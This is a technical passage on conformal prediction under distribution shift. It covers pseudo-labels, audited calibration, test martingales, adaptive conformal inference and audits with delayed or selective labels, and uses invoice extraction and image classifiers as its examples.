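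But symmetry alone does not guarantee that calibration and deployment scores will have the same distribution if the data were not exchangeable to begin with. Suppose calibration scores average 0 and deployment scores average 0.5, as in the earlier example of a new scanner. Subtracting the average of the pooled scores from every score is symmetric, but with equal numbers of each, the averages become −0.25 and 0.25, which are still 0.5 apart. Other symmetric methods can narrow the gap. A method that gives every image the same score would remove it, but its prediction sets would be useless.

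Sharma and Dutta tested Conf-OT under an actual shift by calibrating on ImageNet photographs and testing on sketches. Conf-OT raised marginal APS coverage from about 0.86 to between 0.89 and 0.90 for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. CLIP's sets grew only slightly, from 26.7 to 27.9 classes on average, and the average coverage shortfall per class fell from 0.068 to 0.037. The worst class still had zero coverage with all three models. When Sharma and Dutta varied the temperature and the number of rescaling rounds, marginal coverage ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, but coverage of the worst class never exceeded 0.02.

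Conf-OT corrects the total for each class but does not identify which images belong to it. If the model labels every sketch of an orange as a lemon and vice versa, and the two are equally common, the totals are already correct, so Conf-OT does not correct the errors.

The even spread of photographs and sketches over the same 1,000 classes also favoured Conf-OT, because the class shares from the calibration labels were right for the sketches too. Suppose instead that 10 percent of a company's calibration invoices are in euros, but 40 percent of its new ones are. In a pool with equal numbers of old and new invoices, 25 percent would be in euros. Conf-OT would push this share down to 10 percent, lowering the probability of the correct answer for many of the new invoices.

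### Choosing a stricter threshold

An operator can also leave the predictions unchanged and add a safety margin ε to the coverage level used to set the threshold. By the total variation bound, calibrating at 1 − α + ε guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration and deployment score distributions are at most ε apart. For α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, this means calibrating at 95 percent to guarantee at least 90 percent coverage.

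If the calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, ε = 0.05 corresponds to a rise of about 0.125 in every score. Coverage would fall to 88 percent with the ordinary threshold but only to 94 percent with the stricter one. The stricter threshold produces larger prediction sets whether or not a shift occurs.

The rule stops being useful when ε reaches α, because the operator would then have to calibrate at 100 percent and every set would contain every candidate. With the new scanner, which raised all scores by 0.5, the distance is about 0.20, so the rule returns useless sets for a 90 percent target. Calibrating at 96 percent would have been enough, but the operator would need deployment labels to find that out.

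Calibrating on labelled data that is harder than the deployment data can also provide a margin. Sharma and Dutta calibrated on sketches and tested on ImageNet-V2, which gave APS coverage of 0.906 to 0.919. Calibrating on ImageNet-V2 and testing on sketches fell short, with coverage of about 0.88, only slightly better than with ordinary photographs. They warn that this order of difficulty does not carry over to other collections. Their results at targets of 99 and 99.9 percent also showed that a stricter threshold does little for classes the model fails to recognise.

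### Treating the model's answers as labels

Another approach is to calibrate on pseudo-labels, the model's own answers for the new images, as Sharma and Dutta did when they set class thresholds for sketches. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) analyse how much coverage this can lose. Their nonconformity score for class y is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the raw score of y. It is negative for the model's first choice and positive for every other class, unless there is a tie for first.

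All the pseudo-labels are the model's first choices, so all the calibration scores are negative, and so is any finite threshold. Every prediction set then contains either the first choice or nothing, so coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy. The average set size is about 1 − α under any shift. Pseudo-labels are just as misleading if the scores are already used for a review rule, because treating an extractor's values as correct gives an error rate of zero at every cut-off, and the rule would accept everything.

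Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage with pseudo-labels is at least

1 − α − R,

where R is an average loss on the deployment data. The loss is 1 for each wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer that leads the next class by at least 1 in raw score, and in between for narrower leads. R is therefore at least the model's error rate. If class frequencies stay the same and the images of each class change only by a limited distance, R can exceed its value on the old data by at most that distance times the model's sensitivity to changes in the image. The relation between image and label may change under these assumptions, so density-ratio weights would not generally be enough.

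They then modify the method to make it less optimistic:

1. Keep the model's answer for images where it is confident, and replace it with a random class where its uncertainty exceeds a limit u.
2. Choose u on old labelled images, as the highest limit on a grid for which the resulting threshold reaches the target coverage.
3. Apply the same rule to the new unlabelled images and compute the threshold from their scores.

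Random labels usually have higher scores than the model's first choices, which raises the threshold. If a shift makes the model less certain, more images get random labels, and the threshold rises further. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is never lower than with ordinary pseudo-labels. They do not prove that coverage reaches the target, which would require the extra coverage from the random labels to make up for the model's errors.

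They tested this on small image classifiers with added noise and changes of appearance, using a coverage target of 80 percent. They also tested an entropy-based method from *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It rescales the scores according to the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. The table shows coverage in percent, with the average number of classes per set in brackets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

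| Images, noise level | Old threshold | Pseudo-labels | Partly random labels | Entropy scaling | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9 (0.4) | 33.4 (0.8) | 52.5 (2.3) | 61.7 (3.1) | 80.3 (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0 (0.8) | 29.1 (0.8) | 78.4 (4.8) | 38.6 (1.2) | 80.0 (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4 (4.5) | 42.0 (0.8) | 93.1 (15.2) | 94.8 (17.3) | 79.6 (5.8) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0 (5.0) | 26.4 (0.8) | 86.1 (24.6) | 84.2 (20.5) | 79.7 (17.1) |

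Ordinary pseudo-labels did worse than the old threshold in three of the four cases. Partly random labels raised coverage in all four, but the resulting coverage ranged from 52.5 to 93.1 percent. On the mildly altered CIFAR-100 images, partly random labels produced prediction sets more than twice as large as those from true labels. Without true labels, an operator would not know whether the new threshold was too low, as on the digits, or too high.

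Entropy scaling depends on the model becoming less confident as it makes more errors. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 images, its prediction sets averaged only 1.2 classes and missed the true class more than 60 percent of the time. This suggests the model remained confident in many of its wrong answers.

Siahkali and colleagues also tried raising the pseudo-label threshold by a fixed amount. This improved coverage, but they chose the amount using the model's loss on labelled deployment images, so the experiment does not show how to choose it without labels.

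### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Without new labels, neither these methods nor any better algorithm can determine whether the model is right about images unlike any in the calibration data. Suppose the deployment data include sketches, the calibration data contain only photographs, and the model classifies the sketches as lemons. The sketches may show lemons or oranges. The labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches are the same in either case, so a method that uses only these data returns the same prediction sets.

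To guarantee 90 percent coverage in both cases, "lemon" must be in at least 90 percent of the sets for these sketches, and so must "orange". The sets then contain at least 1.8 classes on average. More generally, if any of M classes could be the true one, each must appear with probability at least 1 − α. Adding up these probabilities gives

average set size ≥ M · (1 − α).

If the data leave all 1,000 ImageNet classes open, the average set must contain at least 900 classes.

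Knowing how common each class is may not help, since swapping the labels of equal numbers of oranges and lemons leaves both totals unchanged. Collecting more unlabelled sketches does not help either, because it gives a more precise picture of how the sketches look but not of what they depict.

A label-free method can therefore do better only by making an assumption that rules out some of these possibilities. LATA, for example, assumes that neighbouring images usually share a label. Such an assumption may be reasonable for a particular system, but the unlabelled data alone cannot confirm it.

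For class-conditional coverage, each class needs its own labelled deployment examples unless an assumption links the classes. Knowing that the model recognises sketches of lynxes, for example, is little help in judging whether it confuses oranges with lemons. Setting a separate threshold for each ImageNet class at α = 0.10 requires at least 9,000 labels.

### Learning where the old model fails

Audited conformal prediction requires some deployment labels but is designed to use a small number well. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) leaves the old model unchanged and trains a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old one is right.

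1. Draw a labelled sample from the deployment population and divide it at random into two parts.
2. Mark each example in the first part according to whether the old model's first choice is correct.
3. Train the audit model to predict these marks from the input and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
4. Use the second part to calibrate the prediction sets with the help of the audit model.

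Step 4 can take two forms. The first replaces the old model's probabilities. If the old model answers "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 70 percent chance of being correct, the new probabilities are 0.70 for "tumour" and 0.30 for "healthy". Split conformal prediction then proceeds as usual. The second sorts inputs into overlapping groups by the audit model's estimate, such as at most 50 percent and at most 70 percent, and calibrates them with the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues.

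Marginal coverage is guaranteed in both cases, however poor the audit model is, because the second part of the sample comes from the deployment population. With groups, coverage also holds within each group that the audit model defines. For groups defined by the old model's true reliability, the guarantee falls by up to

(1 + α) · (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (share of inputs in the true group).

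If a group contains 20 percent of the inputs and the audit model puts 5 percent of all inputs on the wrong side of its boundary, guaranteed coverage for that group at α = 0.10 falls by 27.5 percentage points, from 90 to 62.5 percent. Actual coverage may be much higher.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. They trained the old model on images from one hospital, then drew 90 percent of the deployment images from the same hospital and 10 percent from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled deployment images, all the methods compared reached 90 percent marginal coverage, but ordinary split conformal prediction fell well short on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage on those images with sets of similar average size. Retraining the old model on the new labels produced unnecessarily large sets.

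All the methods in this test used calibration data from the deployment mixture, so the shift was between training and calibration, not between calibration and deployment. The new labels therefore secured the marginal guarantee, while the audit model improved how coverage was distributed among the images. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model. A good one is hard to train on very few labels, and the method must split those labels between training and calibration.

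## Detecting a shift and recalibrating with new labels

Without labels for the deployment data, an operator cannot measure coverage but can watch for signs that the data have changed.

### Warning signs that need no labels

A document system can record how closely each page resembles past ones, as Jin and colleagues' layout retrieval does. It can also compare this month's page embeddings with last month's, and track the average size of its prediction sets and its acceptance rate. None of these quantities measures coverage:

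| Signal | Changes while coverage holds | Stays the same while coverage falls |
|---|---|---|
| Template familiarity | A new supplier uses a clear layout | A known supplier leaves tax out of "Total" |
| Embedding drift | Invoices arrive on yellow paper | Text recognition starts to misread digits |
| Set size | The model becomes less sure but no less accurate | The model confuses two classes with its usual confidence |
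| Acceptance rate | More invoices come from easy templates | The extractor picks the subtotal with its usual confidence |

A change in what "Total" means can leave all four signals unchanged. Set size can even shrink while coverage falls, as it did when Doula and Mühlhäuser lowered a model's temperature. The signals are still useful for deciding which documents to label first.

### Betting against exchangeability

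Once labels arrive, the operator can test whether the new scores still follow the same distribution as the calibration scores. A standard test at the 5 percent level, repeated every week, will eventually raise a false alarm. A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating the test as a running bet, in which a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the new scores will be unusual.

For each new labelled example, the gambler computes

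p = (number of higher scores + u · number of equal scores) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier scores, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new score counts as equal to itself. A low p means that few earlier scores are higher, so the true answer fits badly. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A simple bet on low values multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. This factor averages exactly 1 under exchangeability, so the gambler has no expected profit. Here is how the capital develops over five documents:

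| Document | p | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.52 |

If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An operator who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. A capital of 3.52 is still weak evidence of a shift.

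With the new scanner that raises every score by 0.5, and a large calibration set, the capital would typically reach 100 after about 50 labelled documents. If the scanner arrives after 100 documents with no shift, the simple bet has already lost about 99 percent of its capital, and detection takes nearly twice as long. Better strategies divide the capital among betting on low values, betting on high values and not betting, and reallocate it as results come in.

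Including scores from several fields on the same page would make the p-values dependent and could cause false alarms, so a document system should feed in only one score per document.

### Separating mild shifts from harmful ones

An alarm shows that the data have changed, but not that coverage has dropped. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this on medical expense data by changing the mix of inputs after 500 of 3,000 test examples. Coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose above its 90 percent target, but the martingale still raised an alarm.

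Their monitoring system, WATCH, runs two martingales side by side.

1. The first looks only at the inputs and bets that new ones lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours. It needs no labels.
2. The second uses the scores of the true answers. It starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale.
3. When the first martingale detects a change, a classifier begins to estimate density ratios, and the second martingale weights the calibration scores accordingly.
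4. From then on, the second martingale bets against the claim that the weights are right and the relation between input and answer is unchanged.

The two results together suggest a cause:

| Inputs only | Weighted scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

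On the medical expenses, WATCH adapted its weights and produced narrower intervals at the target coverage, and the second martingale did not trigger an alarm. On CIFAR-10, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness, but it did when 70 percent of the images had the strongest change.

The diagnosis can be wrong if two things change at once. If a new supplier uses an unfamiliar layout and also defines "Total" differently, both martingales may raise an alarm, and the operator would attribute the alarms to the layout. A poor estimate of the density ratio can also set off the second martingale. Its limit on false alarms assumes that the weights are correct and, as Prinster and colleagues added in a correction, that the next example does not depend on the order of the earlier ones.

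They also compared WATCH with a sequential test that tracks misses directly. Both had at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Under concept shift in three tabular datasets, WATCH needed 116 to 190 labelled examples on average to detect the shift, while the other test needed 537 to 803. When they required only a long average time between false alarms, the difference nearly vanished on two of the three datasets. A test on misses also better matches what the operator wants to know, since a martingale on scores reacts to changes that never affect coverage.

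### How many labels an audit needs

The direct way to check coverage is to label a random sample of deployment documents and count the misses. If coverage is 0.90, a sample of 400 independent labels has a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.015.

With a design effect of 2, the standard error is about 0.021, so an observed coverage of 0.86 would be less than two standard errors below the target. With independent labels, it would be 2.7 standard errors below. Even a clear shortfall may come from an unlucky calibration set rather than a shift, but the company needs a new threshold either way.

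For accepted values, the audit can aim to rule out a high error rate instead of estimating it precisely. If 10 percent of accepted values were wrong, a random sample of 22 would contain no error with probability 0.9²², or 0.098. A sample of 22 without an error therefore rules out an error rate of 10 percent or more at 90 percent confidence. Stricter limits need larger samples, as do audits that tolerate an error or two:

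| Errors allowed in the sample | Sample to rule out 10% | Sample to rule out 5% | Sample to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |

The values must come from different documents, and the auditor has to choose the row beforehand. An auditor who plans for 22 values, finds an error and then extends the sample to 38 has two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 90 percent.

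### Recalibrating on the new data

If coverage is too low, the operator can compute a new threshold from labelled deployment data. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested this on the Camelyon17 tissue images, which come from five clinics. They used five vision-only ResNet-34 networks trained on images from three of the clinics.

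They calibrated APS on 1,000 images and averaged the results over the five networks, with 10 calibration samples for each. Coverage met the target on test images from the original clinics but fell short on images from the other two. After they recalibrated on 1,000 images from those two clinics, coverage returned to the target. They plot coverage before and after recalibration as curves but don't state the percentages.

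This result is expected under exchangeability, since the new calibration images came from the same pool as the test images. It is weaker evidence about future patients, because all the images are small patches of 50 large slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. If the two clinics contributed 20 slides and coverage has a within-slide correlation of 0.07, 1,000 patches are equivalent to only about 230 independent ones. Mehrtens and colleagues do not mention using separate slides for recalibration and testing.

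They also point out that each new clinic needs its own calibration set, and that the labels might be better used to improve the classifier.

### Adjusting the level after every label

When the data keep changing, a single recalibration soon goes out of date. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the error level after each labelled example:

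αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The next set uses the level αₜ₊₁ in place of α. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.091, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it to 0.101. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays in balance when one answer in ten is a miss.

The method guarantees the average miss rate over a long stream without any assumption about the data.

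1. If the level falls below 0, the prediction set contains every candidate. The next answer is then a hit, which raises the level again.
2. If the level rises above 1, the set is empty. The next answer is a miss, which lowers it.
3. Since one step changes the level by less than γ, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
4. After T examples, the level has moved by γ times the sum of all the differences α − missₜ. This movement is limited, so the average miss rate must be close to α.

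With α = 0.10, γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.10, the average miss rate over T examples differs from 10 percent by at most 91/T. It is therefore at most 19.1 percent after 1,000 examples and 10.91 percent after 10,000.

A larger γ adapts faster but makes set sizes less stable. With the new scanner and γ = 0.01, coverage would start at 78 percent and recover to about 88 percent after 100 labelled documents, ignoring random fluctuations. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. For the shares they examined, coverage over periods of 500 trading days differed from 90 percent by about as much as would be expected from chance. With a fixed level, coverage for Fannie Mae fell well below 90 percent during the 2008 financial crisis.

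### What the long-run average leaves open

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts adaptive methods, which respond after misses have occurred, with weighted methods, whose guarantee holds at the time of the prediction. This difference matters for new templates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices have a new template and the prediction sets miss the correct total on all 20. If they also miss it on 80 of the other 980, the average miss rate is exactly 10 percent.

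If the 20 invoices arrive in a row, the level does react. This example assumes that their true totals score higher than any calibration example, that the calibration scores stay fixed and that the level starts at 0.10. The first 12 sets miss the total, and the level drops to −0.008. The remaining eight sets contain every candidate, so they cover the total but are useless. The familiar invoices that follow also get much larger sets than they need, until enough hits raise the level again.

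Running the method separately for each template would protect the familiar invoices, but the bound of 91/T gives no guarantee for a template with 20 documents.

### When labels arrive late

The correct total of an invoice may not be known until the supplier complains about the payment. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the case where each label arrives a fixed number of steps late. Their rule applies each correction to the level that produced the error. With a delay of five documents, the level for document 6 is the level for document 1 adjusted by the result for document 1, and the level for document 11 is computed from document 6 in the same way. The stream therefore splits into five sequences, each adjusted using only its own results.

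Each of these sequences has fewer updates, so a delay of d documents raises the bound from 91/T to 91·d/T. With a delay of 50 documents and a stream of 10,000, the average miss rate could differ from the target by up to 45.5 percentage points.

One shared threshold does much better. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, describe a rule that raises or lowers the threshold itself whenever a label arrives, by η · (miss − α). For scores between 0 and 1, the average miss rate then differs from the target by at most

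1/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T,

where d is the longest delay. With η = 0.01 and the same stream and delay, this is 1.5 percentage points.

How much a label delay matters also depends on how long the cause of the errors lasts. El Halabi and Brandt consider the ratio between the delay and the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when each error resembled the one before it, but less well for other patterns. A label that arrives 50 documents late still helps if a new scanner stays in use for months, but not if a batch of bad scans ends after ten pages.

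A company may also lack the staff to follow up every open case. Wang and Simeone therefore let the system track only K randomly chosen predictions at a time and give more weight to the labels it receives, to make up for the lost ones. The deviation from the target then shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)) instead of d/T. Letting K grow like the logarithm of T/d is enough to restore the d/T rate.

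### When only reviewed values get labels

Values sent to a person for review get labels, but accepted values usually go straight into the accounts without them. Suppose a system accepts 600 of 1,000 values and sends 400 for review. Its prediction sets cover 98 percent of the accepted values and 80 percent of the reviewed ones, or about 91 percent overall. If a supplier then redefines a field and coverage among the accepted values drops to 83 percent, overall coverage falls to about 82 percent, but coverage among the reviewed values stays at 80 percent. Adaptive conformal inference that learns only from reviewed values would not detect the change. Even before the change, it would have made the sets too large, because the sets missed the correct value in 20 percent of the examples it learned from.

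Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail decisions, where a court learns about reoffending only for the defendants it releases. In document review the pattern is reversed, and the rejected cases get the labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that nobody can assess a model's accuracy on kinds of cases that never get a label. Reviewing more rejected values therefore cannot replace checking accepted ones.

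*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers the missing information under two conditions. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, and among cases with the same recorded features, that chance must not depend on the answer. A random audit meets both conditions by design, but having clerks pick out suspicious-looking invoices does not, because they may act on something the system never recorded.

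In the example, the company could review all 400 uncertain values as before and check each accepted value with probability 0.05. An audited value then stands for 20 accepted ones. If reviewers find 80 misses among the 400 reviewed values and five among 30 audited ones, the estimated miss rate is

(80 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 = 18 percent.

The standard error is about four percentage points, because the estimate for 600 accepted values depends on only 30 labels.

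The audit rate can vary, as long as the company records it. An audit that finds no errors needs 22 labels, and at a 5 percent rate, collecting them takes about 440 accepted values, which could take years for a small supplier. The company can instead check every accepted value from an unfamiliar template until it has 22 labels, giving each a weight of 1, and then reduce the rate. Layout familiarity is useful for directing these audits because it doesn't have to measure coverage to do so.

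Setting a threshold for accepted values also requires labels for those values, and reviewed values cannot replace them. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a conformal method for selected cases that uses only the calibration scores of cases the same rule would select.

### Adaptive methods with random audits

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) analyses adaptive rules for cases where each label is available with a known probability p. The rules divide each update by p and leave the threshold unchanged when there is no label. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has an expected miss rate within 1/(ηT) + 1/(pT) of the target, where η is the step size and T is the number of documents. With η = 0.01, p = 0.05 and T = 10,000, this bound is 1.2 percentage points.

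The expectation is an average over the auditors' random draws of documents, and a single run can be erratic. At these settings, one audited miss raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 0.18, which is a large jump because the score cannot exceed 1. Lowering η to 0.001 reduces the jump to 0.018 but increases the bound to 10.2 percentage points. In an experiment on locating devices from wireless signals, 10 to 50 percent of the examples had labels, depending on the building, and the miss rate approached the 10 percent target within 2,400 examples.

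*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either returns a prediction set or requests the correct label for each input. The paper assumes that the system never receives the correct label when it returns a set.

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks for the answer and returns no set.
2. From the answer, it works out which of its candidate thresholds would have covered it, and rewards those, with more for stricter thresholds.
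3. For all other inputs, it draws a threshold at random, favouring those with the highest estimated total reward, and returns the corresponding set.

Because the queries are random, the estimated rewards are correct on average even though the system never checks its own sets. For a coverage parameter β and a choice of M thresholds, expected coverage over T inputs is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

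counting each query as a miss. With 32 thresholds, 10,000 inputs and β = 0.90, the system asks for about 460 labels, but guaranteed coverage is only 0.68. With a million inputs, it asks for 1 percent of the labels and the guarantee rises to 0.85.

Measured coverage was usually higher than the guarantee. Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a text classifier that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Rewriting the prompts to evade the classifier lowered its accuracy from 79 to 59 percent. With labels for about 5 percent of the prompts, the method needed larger prediction sets than adaptive conformal inference for the same coverage, but the difference was small given that adaptive conformal inference used every label.

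The guarantee holds however the data change, as long as the changes do not depend on the system's decisions. A fraudulent supplier breaks this condition by noticing which altered invoices get through and sending more of them.
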